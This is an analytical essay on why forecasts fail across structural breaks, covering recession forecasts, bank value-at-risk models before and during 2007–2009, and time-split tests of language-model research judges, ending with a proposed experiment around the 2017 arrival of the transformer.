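In *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (2016), Castle, Clements and Hendry attribute forecast failure in the recession after 2008 mainly to structural breaks. They found that British unemployment was easy to forecast in those years even though output was not, which suggests that the relation between the two had changed. Loungani and Tamirisa's finding that year-ahead forecasts cluster around the long-run average is also consistent with this explanation, because forecasts would cluster that way if forecasters assumed a return to the average.

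A recession isn't necessarily a structural break, and most recessions in industrialized countries have been over within a year. Loungani and Trehan found that forecasts for recovery years, made in April of the year before, were off by 0.1 percentage points on average, compared with 3.5 for recession years. If average growth had fallen for good, the recovery forecasts would also have been much too high. Most of those recessions therefore look like large temporary shocks, after which the old average was again a good guide to growth. The slowdown in British productivity after the financial crisis, which never reversed, is a much better example of a break.

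Another possible explanation is that forecasters had the news but were slow to use it. In 1987 the economist William Nordhaus proposed testing for this by checking whether one forecast revision predicts the next, which it should not do if forecasters take in all the news at once. An and colleagues found that it does. When private forecasters cut a growth forecast by 1 point between October and April, they typically cut it by another 0.35 points by the following October. In recession years the further cut was only about 0.09 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko also found that forecasters update less slowly during American recessions. So slow updating seems weakest in the years whose forecast errors it is supposed to explain, although it may still delay the first cuts.

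Aktuğ and Rezghi (2025), in *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Forecasts*, used data from more than 150 countries and found that the IMF overreacts to news, though less so to bad news. Sholomytskyi (2026), in *Looking for Underlying Structure in WEO Forecasts*, found that the IMF makes too little use of how other economies move with the United States and China. Forecasters can evidently overreact to some news and neglect other news.

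Forecasters also copy each other. Loungani and Trehan cite a study of three countries by Gallo, Granger and Jeon, in which each forecaster's predictions depended strongly on the previous month's average forecast. Herding can keep a whole group wrong for longer, but it doesn't explain why the group starts out too optimistic. In late 2022, by contrast, most forecasters predicted a recession.

The last explanation is that false alarms about recessions are bad for business. *The Arcane Art of Predicting Recessions* (Loungani, 2000) quotes a private forecaster, Gary Shilling, as saying that "whistle-blowers are unemployable". If this were the main reason, forecasters without customers should do better. The IMF's economists have different employers and pressures, yet their forecasts from April of the year before missed 147 of the 153 recessions, while private forecasters missed 148. This isn't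 decisive, because the two groups read each other's forecasts. The 2022 episode also fits this explanation poorly, since most economists in that poll were willing to predict a recession.

An and colleagues also looked at booms, years when a country's growth was more than one standard deviation above its average. Forecasters missed those too, and even in December of the boom year their forecasts were about 1.5 points too low. A fear of announcing bad news can't explain that. An and colleagues take the finding as a sign both that forecasters lack information and that they are reluctant to absorb news of any kind. The errors could also come partly from choosing the years afterwards. The best forecast for the roll of a die is 3.5, but if we look only at the rolls that came up 1, every forecast will be 2.5 too high even though nothing was wrong with the forecasts.

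The evidence is strongest against the view that incentives explain all of the failures, but it doesn't clearly separate the other explanations. The models help a little with that. In June 2008 the San Francisco model with both kinds of data put the probability of recession at 98%, while forecasters still expected the year to end with growth. This suggests that forecasters left information unused in that recession, while the lack of warning before the pandemic suggests that the 2020 recession was a real surprise. A track record can show how often forecasters missed recessions and how late they caught up, but it can't establish why, because it never includes the same forecaster facing the same data with different incentives, or the same shock with more warning.

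### How average accuracy hides the failures

Forecasts made in April of the year before were right about whether a recession was coming in 1,150 of An and colleagues' 1,306 cases (88.1%). A forecaster who never predicted a recession would have been right in 1,153 (88.3%). The San Francisco hard-data model also did no better than this: it was right in 273 of 316 months, the same number as if it had never given a warning.

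Averaging also hides the size of large errors. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office found no substantial bias in the IMF's short-term growth forecasts outside recessions and crises. If private forecasts were also right on average in normal years, errors of −4.8 points in 12% of years would bring the average error over all years to about −0.6 points, which looks like mild optimism.

A research judge can get a good score in the same way. If the leading research direction keeps its lead in nine years out of ten, a judge that always picks the current leader will be right in 90% of years, but wrong in the one year when a laboratory could gain most from changing course. The judge's developers would need to report its accuracy separately for years in which the lead changed, and compare its accuracy with that of always picking the leader. Because of the problem with the die, they would also need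 to report how often the judge predicted a change that never came.

Tests of learned research judgment may cover few changes of research direction, however many ideas they include. Ten thousand pairs of ideas from after a single change all depend on that change, much as the 40 recessions of 2009 were largely one event. The economists' record may also be too pessimistic a guide to judges that only rank ideas. The slump of 2009 hit most countries at once, so a forecaster who only had to rank them by growth might have done better.

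## Deployed systems: risk models fitted to the Great Moderation

Banks that misjudged their risks in 2007 lost billions because they had used statistical models to decide how much risk to take and how much capital to hold against it. These models resemble a research judge more closely than a published growth forecast does. Banks used them every day and checked them regularly, but had fitted them to recent data from an unusually calm period.

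### The Great Moderation

American output became much steadier in the mid-1980s. Stock and Watson (2003), in *Has the Business Cycle Changed and Why?*, report that annual growth had a standard deviation (its typical distance from the average) of 2.7 percentage points in the 1970s and 2.6 in the 1980s, but only 1.5 from 1990 to 2001. Average growth stayed close to 3% throughout. Economists call this fall in volatility the Great Moderation. It was broad, as about 40% of the 168 economic series that Stock and Watson tested had a significant break in variance between 1983 and 1985.

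*Has The U.S. Economy Become More Stable?* (Kim and Nelson, 1999) dated the change to the first quarter of 1984. *Output Fluctuations in the United States* (McConnell and Perez Quiros, 1998), an early version of an article published in 2000, arrived at the same quarter by a different method. The paper fitted an equation in which each quarter's growth depends on the previous quarter's, then searched for the date at which the size of the equation's errors changed. The variance of the errors was 1.20 before 1984 and 0.26 afterwards. The equation's coefficients showed no significant break.

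The recognition lag was therefore about fifteen years, counting to the first published articles. Stock and Watson did find an unpublished 1990 memo on the subject by two economists at the US central bank, so a few specialists noticed within about six years. But even with data up to 2001, Stock and Watson's 67% confidence interval for the date ran from late 1982 to the third quarter of 1985, and some economists still thought the change had been gradual.

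The causes were even less certain. Stock and Watson attributed 10–25% of the moderation to better policy, 20–30% to identifiable luck (such as milder shocks to commodity prices), and the remaining 40–60% to unknown kinds of luck. Readers in 2003 had good reason to doubt that the calm would last.

### How value-at-risk works

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss a bank expects to exceed on only a small, stated share of days. In *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test* (2009), Haldane, then the Bank of England's director for financial stability, traces its rise to the stock market crash of October 1987. Two years after the crash, the chairman of JP Morgan asked for a daily report on how much the bank could lose if the next day went relatively badly.

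The most common way to calculate VaR is historical simulation. A bank that holds £100 million of shares might use a training window of 500 trading days. The model applies each day's price changes to today's holdings and sorts the 500 hypothetical profits and losses by size. One per cent of 500 is 5, so the fifth-largest loss is the 99% VaR. If this is £2 million, the bank expects to lose more than £2 million on about one day in 100. A day with a larger loss is called a breach, and about two or three a year are normal.

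O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, studied five large American banks, three of which used plain historical simulation. The banks' training windows ran from one to five years and averaged about three. A short window reflects new conditions sooner, but the limit then depends on a handful of days and will be low if none of them was very bad. A long window is more likely to include a crash but is slower to reflect a change. For some products, such as subprime mortgages (home loans to people with poor credit records), there was little choice of window because hardly any existed before 1998.

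These windows covered only the last few years of the Great Moderation, which were calm even for that period. Jorion (2009), in *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis*, puts the average daily volatility of American shares at about 0.7% from 2004 to 2006. A window covering the whole Great Moderation would have included the 1987 crash.

Some arithmetic shows what happens when such a period ends. If daily results follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the 99% limit is a loss of $2.33\sigma$. If volatility becomes $k$ times as large and the limit stays where it was, the probability of a breach is

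$$\Phi\left(-\frac{2.33}{k}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

| Volatility | Breaches per 100 days | Breaches per year of 250 days |
|---|---|---|
| As in the training window | 1 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 times as high | 6 | 15 |
| Twice as high | 12 | 31 |
| Three times as high | 22 | 55 |

This is a shift in variance, not in the average, so the theory of location shifts applies to it only if volatility is the series being forecast.

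A research judge that attaches probabilities to its verdicts has the same weakness. If luck comes to matter more, anyone who relies on those probabilities will take too much risk.

### The breaches of 2007–2009

By the autumn of 2007, the Swiss bank UBS had reported 16 breaches of its 99% limit, its first since 1998, according to *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*. Credit Suisse had reported seven, after two in the first half of the year. Jorion counts 29 for UBS in all of 2007. UBS had none in the first half, so the 29 fell within about 125 trading days, a rate of 23%, which is close to the rate expected if volatility tripled. This doesn't prove that volatility tripled, because a long run of losses on mortgage investments would also cause breaches by lowering the average result.

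The counts are hard to compare across banks. Most American banks published a 95% limit, which a bank should expect to breach about three times a quarter. Bear Stearns reported ten breaches, Goldman Sachs five and Lehman Brothers three, so Lehman's record looked normal a year before it went bankrupt. *Exceptions to the rule* concludes that breaches could not be used to predict which banks would fail.

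O'Brien and Szerszen had more uniform data, the confidential daily results and 99% limits of their five banks. Before June 2007, losses almost never exceeded the limits, and the average limit was roughly twice as large as it needed to be. Afterward, losses exceeded the limit on 2.7–4% of days at three banks, and on 5% and 10% of days at the other two. These breaches came in clusters because the limits took months to rise. At the two worst banks, the limits barely moved despite continuing large losses.

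Haldane's explanation was that banks and regulators had learned from a "Golden Decade", 1998 to 2007. He compared British data for those years with records going back to 1857. Over the full record, the standard deviation was about 4 times its Golden Decade level for output growth, 5 times for unemployment, 7 times for inflation and 12 times for earnings growth. British rules called for banks to test themselves against the kind of bad year that comes once in 25 years. Output fell 1.4% in the worst year of the 25 before 2007, while the equivalent fall for the full record was 3.8%.

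The long record includes two world wars, so it probably overstates the risk of an ordinary peacetime year. Haldane's figures for share prices also complicate the explanation, because monthly changes had the same standard deviation, 4.1%, in the Golden Decade as over three centuries. Extreme changes were far more common in the long record, so a model fitted to British shares in the Golden Decade would have had the right volatility but badly underestimated the chance of a crash.

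### What mortgage analysts knew

The losses began with American mortgages, and here the analysts' own forecasts survive. Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2009), in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, split the rise in foreclosures into two factors:

$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{df}{dp} \times \frac{dp}{dt}$$

Here $f$ is foreclosures, $p$ is house prices and $t$ is time. Analysts could have been wrong about the first factor, how strongly foreclosures respond to prices, or the second, where prices were heading.

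In August 2005, one investment bank published five scenarios for house prices over the next three years.

| Scenario | Annual change in house prices | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | +11% | 15% |
| Modestly aggressive | +8% | 15% |
| Base | Slowing to +5% | 50% |
| Pessimistic | 0% | 15% |
| Meltdown | −5% | 5% |

In the meltdown scenario, the bank predicted that securities built from that year's subprime loans would lose 17.1% of their value. House prices then fell slightly faster than the scenario assumed, and by 2008 market prices implied losses of 17–22%. The bank had forecast the losses from a meltdown very well, but it had given the meltdown only a one in twenty chance of happening. Its report tabulated the consequences but did not discuss them.

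Gerardi and colleagues found the same thing at other banks. Analysts at one wrote in December 2005 that a national fall in prices seemed remote, because annual price growth had never been negative in data going back to at least 1972. Analysts at another repeatedly saw signs of "stabilization" in their monthly reports from December 2006, and in September 2007 they wrote that prices were "near the bottom". Their November report began with the word "UGLY!" Like the forecasters who missed recessions, these analysts kept expecting the old pattern to return.

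The exception was the rating agency Standard & Poor's, which considered a severe fall in prices, of 30% on the coasts and 10% inland, but predicted losses of only 5.8%. Analysts at one of the banks objected at the time that this was less than half their own estimate for the same scenario.

The distinction between the two factors also matters for research judges. A judge might have learned correctly that cheaper computing favours larger training sets over new model designs, but its verdicts will still be wrong if it underestimates the chance that computing will become much cheaper. Most judges output only a verdict, so a user can't tell which factor the judge got wrong. Asking for verdicts under several stated conditions would at least separate the two kinds of error.

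### Calm windows, incentives or the form of the model?

If short, calm training windows were the main problem, models fitted to longer or rougher periods should have done better. Gerardi and colleagues tested this with records of home ownership in Massachusetts, where house prices had fallen in the early 1990s. They fitted one model to 1990–2004, which included that fall, and another to 2000–2004, when hardly any of the homeowners owed more than their homes were worth. They then gave both models actual house prices up to the end of 2007.

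| Training window | Share of foreclosures predicted, 2004 buyers | Share of foreclosures predicted, 2005 buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2004, including a fall in prices | A little over half | One third |
| 2000–2004, no fall in prices | About 85% | 63% |

The model with the short, calm window performed much better. Gerardi and colleagues attribute this mainly to its higher estimate of the extra risk of subprime buyers, a group that had changed since the 1990s. The calm window did not harm the estimate of the first factor, the response to prices, partly because the model's curved form let it extrapolate to falling prices, but it was more harmful for the second factor. Even there, adding a few years to the window would not have helped, because the analysts who thought a national fall in prices was very unlikely were already using more than thirty years of data.

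The banks' trading results are also evidence against blaming short windows as such. When O'Brien and Szerszen calculated their own limits from each bank's past profits and losses, a one-year window did slightly better than a two-year one. The biggest improvement came from keeping the two-year window but switching to GARCH, a type of model in which a large loss today immediately raises the volatility forecast for tomorrow. The GARCH limits were still breached too often in the crisis, but less often than the banks' own, and the breaches no longer clustered. However, a single very bad day could push the next forecasts too high.

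Other errors of form were unrelated to the window. Jorion describes how UBS treated top-rated slices of mortgage securities as if they were ordinary top-rated company bonds. The value of such a slice barely moves until losses on the underlying mortgages reach a threshold, after which it can collapse, and no amount of data on company bonds would have revealed this.

The assumption that results are normally distributed is another possible cause. In August 2007, the finance chief of Goldman Sachs spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Haldane notes that under a normal distribution, even a daily loss of 7.26 standard deviations should happen only about once in the age of the universe. If volatility had tripled, a 25-standard-deviation move would still be more than 8 standard deviations at the new volatility. So a calm window can't explain such losses alone unless volatility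 rose far more than that.

The case for blaming incentives rests partly on testimony. Haldane recounts a meeting before the crisis at which officials asked why banks tested themselves only against mild shocks. One banker replied that staff had no reason to show managers anything worse, because in a severe shock they would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the government would have to rescue the bank anyway. Calomiris (2008) also blames incentives, particularly the conflict of interest between asset managers and their clients. *Is there a "good" Measure of Market Risk during a Financial Crisis?* (2013) argues that the capital penalties for inaccurate models were too weak to make banks choose the most reliable model.

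Yet O'Brien and Szerszen's banks set their limits too high in the calm years, whereas a bank that wanted to hold as little capital as possible would have set them low. This is only moderate evidence against the incentive explanation, because regulators also punish breaches. *UBS incurred a VAR breach in Q4* reports that under Swiss rules, a fifth breach in twelve months raises a bank's capital requirement. Part of the excess came from accounting, since the banks counted fees in their daily profits but left them out of VaR.

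Gerardi and colleagues reject the popular theory that mortgage lenders grew careless because they sold their loans to investors who couldn't judge them. Most of the uncertainty about losses concerned house prices, which investors could follow as well as lenders could. According to Bet On It's *Conditional Insight, Unconditional Disaster*, a later paper, *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012), similarly finds that insiders and outsiders alike were far too optimistic about house prices. Incentives could still have influenced the 5% probability that analysts gave to a meltdown, since nobody can check what they privately believed.

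Different faults probably caused different losses. Slow models fitted to calm years explain much of the clustering of breaches, the form of the model explains why UBS missed the risk in its mortgage holdings, and misplaced confidence in house prices explains why so many investors bought the securities. How much incentives added to each is unclear. One crisis isn't enough to tell, because all these faults were present at once and the thousands of bad days and foreclosures had a common origin. It does show that a regularly supervised system with years of good test results can go from too cautious to far too lax within months. The one partial repetition is a similar cluster of breaches that O'Brien and an earlier co-author found at six large American banks after Russia's default in August 1998.

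### Calibrating to a crisis

In 2009 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, told banks to add a second measure called stressed VaR. A bank calculates it from its current holdings, but with price changes from a twelve-month period of severe stress, such as 2007–08. The capital requirement depends on the sum of ordinary and stressed VaR. The committee later replaced VaR in this calculation with the average loss on the worst days, again calibrated to a period of stress.

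Suppose volatility under stress is three times its calm level, and set the ordinary VaR of a calm year to 1. The old rule required capital of 1 in calm years and 3 in a crisis. The new rule requires $1 + 3 = 4$ in calm years and $3 + 3 = 6$ in a crisis. A bank therefore needs four times as much capital in calm years, and the extra capital could otherwise have supported more lending or trading. In return, its requirement rises by only half in a crisis, instead of tripling when capital is hardest to raise.

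Another drawback of stressed limits is that they give practically no early sign of changing conditions. In calm years, a limit set for tripled volatility would be $3 \times 2.33 \approx 7$ standard deviations away, so losses would almost never breach it. Ordinary VaR is still needed to detect such changes early.

Crisis data can also make banks too cautious once the crisis has passed. O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017), in *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk*, extended their study and found that the banks' limits were too conservative again after the crisis, as one would expect if markets calmed down while the worst days were still in the training windows. This also suggests that much of the rise in volatility was temporary, and so not a structural break in the strict sense. After a lasting break, the newer data would still have been the right data to use.

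For a research judge, the equivalent of stressed calibration would be to give extra weight to records from a period when the ranking of research directions changed. Banks could choose 2008 because everyone knew it had been a crisis. A laboratory would first have to establish when such a change took place in its own field, and changes in machine learning also take time to recognize. It would also be assuming that the next change will resemble the last. Extra weight on a period when new model designs overtook larger training sets could make a judge worse at spotting the reverse. Stressed calibration makes a bank's limits more cautious whatever the next crisis looks like, but there is no equivalent cautious choice when ranking research directions.

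## Tests of learned research judges on later papers

A bank could find out within weeks that its value-at-risk model had stopped working, because each day's result tested the limit set the day before. Research judges are too new to have a comparable track record. The best direct evidence comes from a handful of time-split tests, whose test papers are between a few months and about five years newer than the latest training records.

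### A judge of management research, five years on

Gong and colleagues ran the test with the longest gap between training and test articles. They fine-tuned one copy of the language model Qwen3-30B on 3,368 management journal articles published between 2015 and 2020, and another copy on 4,479 recent ones. Both copies then sorted 120 pitches from articles published after June 2025 into four journal tiers, with 30 pitches from each tier. The copy trained on recent articles got 58.3% right and the copy trained on older articles got 46.7%, compared with 25% for random guessing. That older copy still beat a panel of journal editors and board members, whose majority vote was right on 41.6% of the pitches where one tier won the vote.

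The difference is 14 pitches, 70 right against 56. With so few pitches, each score has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so the real loss could be much smaller or larger than 12 points. The older judge was also trained on a quarter fewer articles, which may explain some of the loss.

Gong and colleagues found that the older judge put about 50% too many pitches in the top tier. They think the features that make a pitch good have stayed much the same, but the "quality bar" has risen because journals now receive more submissions and accept a smaller share of them.

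If that is right, the change is a location shift. It would also be a relative shift if the bar rose more for some topics than others, perhaps because editors have tired of those topics.

Correcting the base rate might close some or all of the gap. Only 30 pitches belonged in the top tier, so 50% too many means the judge gave about 45 top-tier verdicts, at least 15 of them wrong. Suppose the 15 least certain are moved down a tier. If all 15 become correct, the judge's score rises from 56 to 71 correct verdicts, or 59%, which closes the whole gap. If only half become correct, the score is about 53%. If some of the 15 belonged in the top tier, the gain is smaller still. A higher bar might also have moved the boundaries between the lower tiers, which would leave more verdicts to correct.

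A better check would be to show the older judge two pitches at a time and ask which is better. Gong and colleagues did this with a different, recently trained management judge, which chose correctly in 84.3% of 300 pairs. If the older judge ranked pairs as well as its newer counterpart, only its threshold for a good pitch would have shifted, and a laboratory that took the ten highest-ranked pitches would be unaffected. If it ranked them worse, correcting the base rate would recover only part of the lost accuracy.

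The surplus of top-tier verdicts could also come from the mix of tiers in the training set. A judge learns from that set how common each tier is, so if the 2015–2020 set had a larger share of top-tier articles, it would produce the same surplus even if editors' standards had not changed. Comparing the mix of tiers in the two training sets would help to settle this.

A judge's confidence may matter more to a laboratory than its average accuracy. Across eight social sciences, Gong and colleagues' up-to-date judges were right on 94.6% of the 10% of pitches on which they were most confident, and the researchers propose fast-tracking such pitches. It is an open question whether an out-of-date judge could be used this way safely, because assigning the top tier too often would fast-track weak ideas.

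### Citation judges on papers from 2025

Tong and colleagues trained eight citation judges, each from a different base model, on pairs of papers published up to the end of 2024. They tested each judge on 1,000 held-out pairs from the training years and on 904 pairs from 2025. They showed each judge every pair in both orders and counted a pair as correct only if the judge picked the right paper both times. Random guessing would score 25% on average if the judge guessed separately for each order, and 50% if it picked the same paper in both.

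The table lists the judges by base model, with the model's size in billions of parameters at the end of its name.

| Base model | Released | Training years | 2025 papers | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | July 2025 | 82.7% | 83.1% | +0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | August 2025 | 77.3% | 80.9% | +3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | September 2024 | 81.5% | 73.9% | −7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | September 2024 | 79.9% | 72.5% | −7.4 |
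| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 76.6% | 68.8% | −7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | September 2024 | 72.8% | 65.9% | −6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | September 2024 | 61.9% | 66.3% | +4.4 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | July 2024 | 57.9% | 58.7% | +0.8 |

With this many pairs, changes of up to about four points could be due to chance, but the four falls of around seven points are too large for that. All eight judges learned from the same records, so differences in training records don't explain why the newer base models held up while most of the older ones didn't.

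Smaller citation gaps may explain part of the drop on the 2025 test, but not the 12 points that the Qwen2.5-32B judge lost in computer science. Papers from 2025 had little time to gather citations, so Tong and colleagues lowered the minimum gap between the two papers in a pair from 32 citations to 12 in mathematics and in a group of smaller fields, and closer pairs are harder to judge. They kept the minimum at 32 in computer science.

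| Field | Qwen3-30B judge | Qwen2.5-32B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 83.5% → 85.7% | 82.7% → 70.7% |
| Mathematics | 89.7% → 86.5% | 86.8% → 73.1% |
| Physics | 81.2% → 83.3% | 79.4% → 77.7% |
| Other fields | 77.4% → 77.0% | 78.4% → 73.5% |

The Qwen3-30B judge did slightly better on the same computer science pairs, so a harder test can't be the whole explanation. It may explain more of the fall in mathematics, which had only 104 pairs from 2025.

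Another explanation is that the newer models knew more about 2025. Tong and colleagues looked into this using release dates. The Qwen3-30B judge scored 83.4% on papers from January to July 2025, which its base model might have read, and 81.4% on papers from September to December, which it could not have read because they came out after its release. For the Qwen3-4B judge, the scores were 80.9% and 80.4%. Memory of the test papers themselves therefore seems to explain little of the judges' success.

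This check has two weaknesses. Only 194 pairs come from the later months, so the true change for the larger judge could be anywhere from a fall of about eight points to a rise of about four, a range that includes the fall in the Qwen2.5 judges. The check also doesn't account for indirect knowledge. A model released in July 2025 may have been trained on half a year of discussion about which topics were becoming popular. This would help it judge a paper from that October, an advantage the older Qwen models didn't have.

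A third possibility is that computer science itself changed. Work on training models to reason by reinforcement learning surged around the start of 2025, and a judge whose knowledge ended in 2024 might have undervalued it. Another experiment by Tong and colleagues makes this more plausible. They trained a second Qwen2.5-32B judge on computer science papers alone, and it scored 79.1% on physics papers, almost the same as the 79.4% scored by the judge trained on every field. What the model learned about citations therefore carried over to another science with almost no loss, yet its score within computer science fell 12 points in a year.

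Neither of the last two explanations fits the two weakest judges. The Llama model is the oldest, but its judge did not get worse. However, that judge was right on only 58% of pairs to begin with, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

Part of the fall also came from the base models. Before any training on citations, Qwen2.5-32B scored 63.5% on the earlier pairs and 59.3% on the later ones, which accounts for 4.2 of the 7.6 points. The other 3.4 points arose because training raised the score by 18.0 points on the earlier pairs but only 14.6 on the later ones. Most of what the judge learned was still useful a year later. The scoring rule also doesn't distinguish a judge with outdated preferences from one that has become unsure and changes its answer when the order of the pair changes, since both lose points.

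These results don't test for common shifts or for shifts between fields, because the two papers in each 2025 pair came out in the same month and share their first two subject categories. Shifts between topics within a category can still affect the scores. On separate sets of pairs matched closely by topic or by author, training improved the two Qwen3 judges by 8 to 12 points, compared with 13 and 19 points on the main test. This suggests that the judges learned something about which topics do well, but that much of what they learned doesn't depend on the topic.

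### Judges of benchmark results

Wen and colleagues have stronger evidence that a judge needs up-to-date knowledge. They fine-tuned two OpenAI models on the same pairs of ideas and tested them on 1,585 pairs from after their June 2024 cut-off. GPT-4.1, whose knowledge ends at about that date, improved from 51.9% to 77.0%. GPT-3.5, whose knowledge ends in September 2021, improved only from 45.0% to 53.7%. They suspect that GPT-4.1 did better partly because it reasons better and partly because it knew about more recent research, but the two models differ in both respects, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

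If recent knowledge matters a lot, a judge can go out of date in two ways. Its preferences can become wrong, as the theory of structural breaks would predict, or it can lack the knowledge needed to interpret new ideas. Retraining on new outcomes would help with the first problem, but the second might require a newer base model. Wen and colleagues' system also searches the literature for papers related to each idea, which might supply recent knowledge that an old base model lacks. They limited the search to papers from before June 2024 so that it couldn't reveal the answers. Extending the search up to the date of each new idea would show how much searching can make up for an old base model.

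The 77% score is hard to interpret as a measure of ageing because all the test pairs come from after the cut-off. Without a score on held-out pairs from before the cut-off, we can't tell how much accuracy the judge lost, if any. Wen and colleagues did check that the judge wasn't just favouring newer ideas. It was about as accurate when the older idea won as when the newer one did.

They also tested the judge on 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas, which no model could have read about. It got 21 right, or 63.6%. The margin of error is about 16 points, so the result is consistent with both random guessing and the 77% on published ideas.

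Mule and colleagues also report an accuracy of 77%, but their main test divided the ideas from each period between training and test instead of splitting them by time, so the judge had already seen outcomes from the same years. A second test used 705 pairs from papers published in 2024 or later, all from outside language processing, the field the judge had learned from. Accuracy fell to 45.7%, and the best of their other judges reached 49.1%. They also required the right answer with each pair shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

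Time alone can't explain the fall, because the field and the model that wrote the descriptions of the ideas also changed, and the new test kept close contests that the old one had left out. When Mule and colleagues tried the same judges on Wen and colleagues' test pairs, the first scored 63.4% and the best 67.5%. Those pairs also include ideas from after June 2024, so newer ideas alone don't push these judges below 50%.

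One of their judges shows how an old base model could do harm. During training, its written reasoning shrank to brief remarks, such as calling one idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. Preferring recent ideas is a good rule in a field that improves steadily, but a judge can apply it only if it can identify which ideas are recent. A judge with an old base model could do this for old ideas but might have to guess for the newest ones.

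### How later knowledge leaks into a test

A time-split test is meant to limit the judge to information available at the forecast origin. Later knowledge can still leak in through the base model, the outcomes used for training, or the descriptions of the ideas.

The base model is the most obvious way for later information to have reached Gong and colleagues' older judge. The judge learned its preferences from articles published by 2020, but its base model dates from 2025 and was probably trained on a lot of text about the pandemic, remote work and AI chatbots. These topics would have been new to a judge actually built in 2020, which might have scored well below 46.7%.

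The dates of the outcomes are easier to overlook. Tong and colleagues collected papers up to December 2025 and trained their judges on those published by the end of 2024. If they counted citations at about the time they collected the papers, the counts include citations made during 2025. Nearly all the citations to a paper from November 2024 would date from that year. The judges would then have learned partly from what researchers valued in 2025, the year of the test. A judge trained only on data available by the end of 2024 might have done worse.

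Descriptions can also leak outcomes. Gong and colleagues had a 2025 language model write the pitches, and Wen and colleagues used a 2024 model to summarize ideas. Both groups told the models to leave out results, but a model whose training data included those results may still describe successful methods with a little more care or emphasis.

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of Time*, went further than most to keep later evidence out. Each model worked in a sealed computing environment with no internet access and used a fixed set of files, usually from before January 2025, to predict later outcomes, such as which of four papers from the same conference would get the most citations. The researchers chose a cutoff date after each model's knowledge ended, and moved it to September 2025 for a model whose knowledge extended through August. They tested general-purpose models with no special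 training as judges, so the scores don't show how learned research judgment ages, but others could copy the method.

Ye and colleagues also compared predictions of conference awards for papers from before and after the cut-off. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 47.2% to 29.5%, as one would expect if it remembered some of the earlier awards. But GPT-5.2's score rose from 3.5% to 28.7%, and seven of the eleven models did better on the later papers. There were four possible answers, so a score of 3.5% is far worse than guessing and must have some cause other than a lack of foresight. They caution that the two sets of papers may differ in difficulty. A drop or rise after the cut-off is therefore only weak evidence for or against leakage.

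### Rewards for matching later papers

Some developers train models to propose ideas instead of judging them, and use later papers to judge the proposals. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models on machine learning papers from 2024. To test a model, they gave it a research question and some earlier papers, and compared its proposal with papers from 2025. Each proposal's score was its highest similarity to any of the ten most relevant 2025 papers. Training raised the average score of their largest model from 63.0 to 69.7 out of 100.

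Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the score favours mainstream and incremental work by construction. They didn't measure this bias, but it could be large. If each new paper in the right area has a 1% chance of closely matching a given proposal, the chance of at least one match is over 99% in an area with 500 new papers but about 5% in an area with five, even if the proposals are equally good.

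This matters most around a turning point, when a new direction may have very few papers. A model trained to match the literature would learn to follow the majority just when departing from it was most valuable. Wang and colleagues note that they haven't tested longer horizons or more disruptive changes. They asked experts to compare 60 of the model's proposals with proposals derived from published papers on the same questions. The experts preferred the model's proposal 25 times and the paper's 25 times, with 10 ties. So the model's proposals weren't poor, at least by the standards of the time.

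Tong and colleagues' idea generator has a related problem. On papers from after its training period, its ideas beat those of the untrained model 83% of the time, slightly more often than on earlier papers. But other language models judged the ideas, because nobody had carried them out. If the generator and the judges shared an outdated preference, the win rate would stay high.

### A test across a known break

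None of these studies trains a judge on research from before a known turning point and tests it on research from afterwards. Tong and colleagues' training and test data may happen to fall on either side of a turning point in computer science, but their study's design could not show this.

Waiting for the next break would be slow. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, point out that the delay before measures such as citations become available makes it hard to run tests that control for time and keep the answers out of a model's training data. New papers avoid this leakage but have no outcomes yet, and the outcomes of older papers may already be in current models' training data. Trehan and Chopra instead used the next steps that authors recommend in their own papers. These are available immediately, but they show what researchers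 planned to do rather than which plans succeeded.

A historical experiment in language processing would avoid the wait, because that field has already been through a suitable change of method. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in June 2017, and over the next two years or so it displaced the recurrent networks that had dominated the field. The experiment would train a judge using only information available in early June 2017, then test it on papers from 2018 and 2019. If success is measured by citations in a paper's first two years, the training papers would have to date from before June 2015 for their counts to be complete.

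The base model is the hard part, because today's models were all trained on text showing that transformers won, and telling one to ignore this wouldn't work. The researchers would have to train a base model from scratch on text from before June 2017. Papers, books and newspapers with fixed dates would be safer sources than web pages, which people edit later. A small model might be enough. In Gong and colleagues' tests on management research, a judge with 4 billion parameters did as well as much larger ones, and in Tong and colleagues' tests even a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned something. To check for leaks, the researchers could test the base model on names and terms that nobody used before the cut-off.

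A simpler version would use a classifier that counts words and has no base model. It would be less accurate, but it couldn't contain information from after 2017. If a judge built on a modern language model did well on the later papers while the classifier failed, hindsight would be one likely reason. In either version, the judge should read the original abstracts, because a modern summary could reveal the answer.

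To detect a relative shift, the test pairs should include many that compare a transformer paper with a recurrent one. Pairs within each direction would show whether the judge could still recognise good work of a given kind. The researchers would also need a comparison field, one whose methods didn't change in those years, to measure how much any judge loses simply by getting older. The results might look like this, with invented figures for accuracy before and after June 2017:

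| Field | Pairs within a direction | Pairs between directions |
|---|---|---|
| No change of method | 76% → 73% | 76% → 73% |
| Change of method | 76% → 72% | 76% → 35% |

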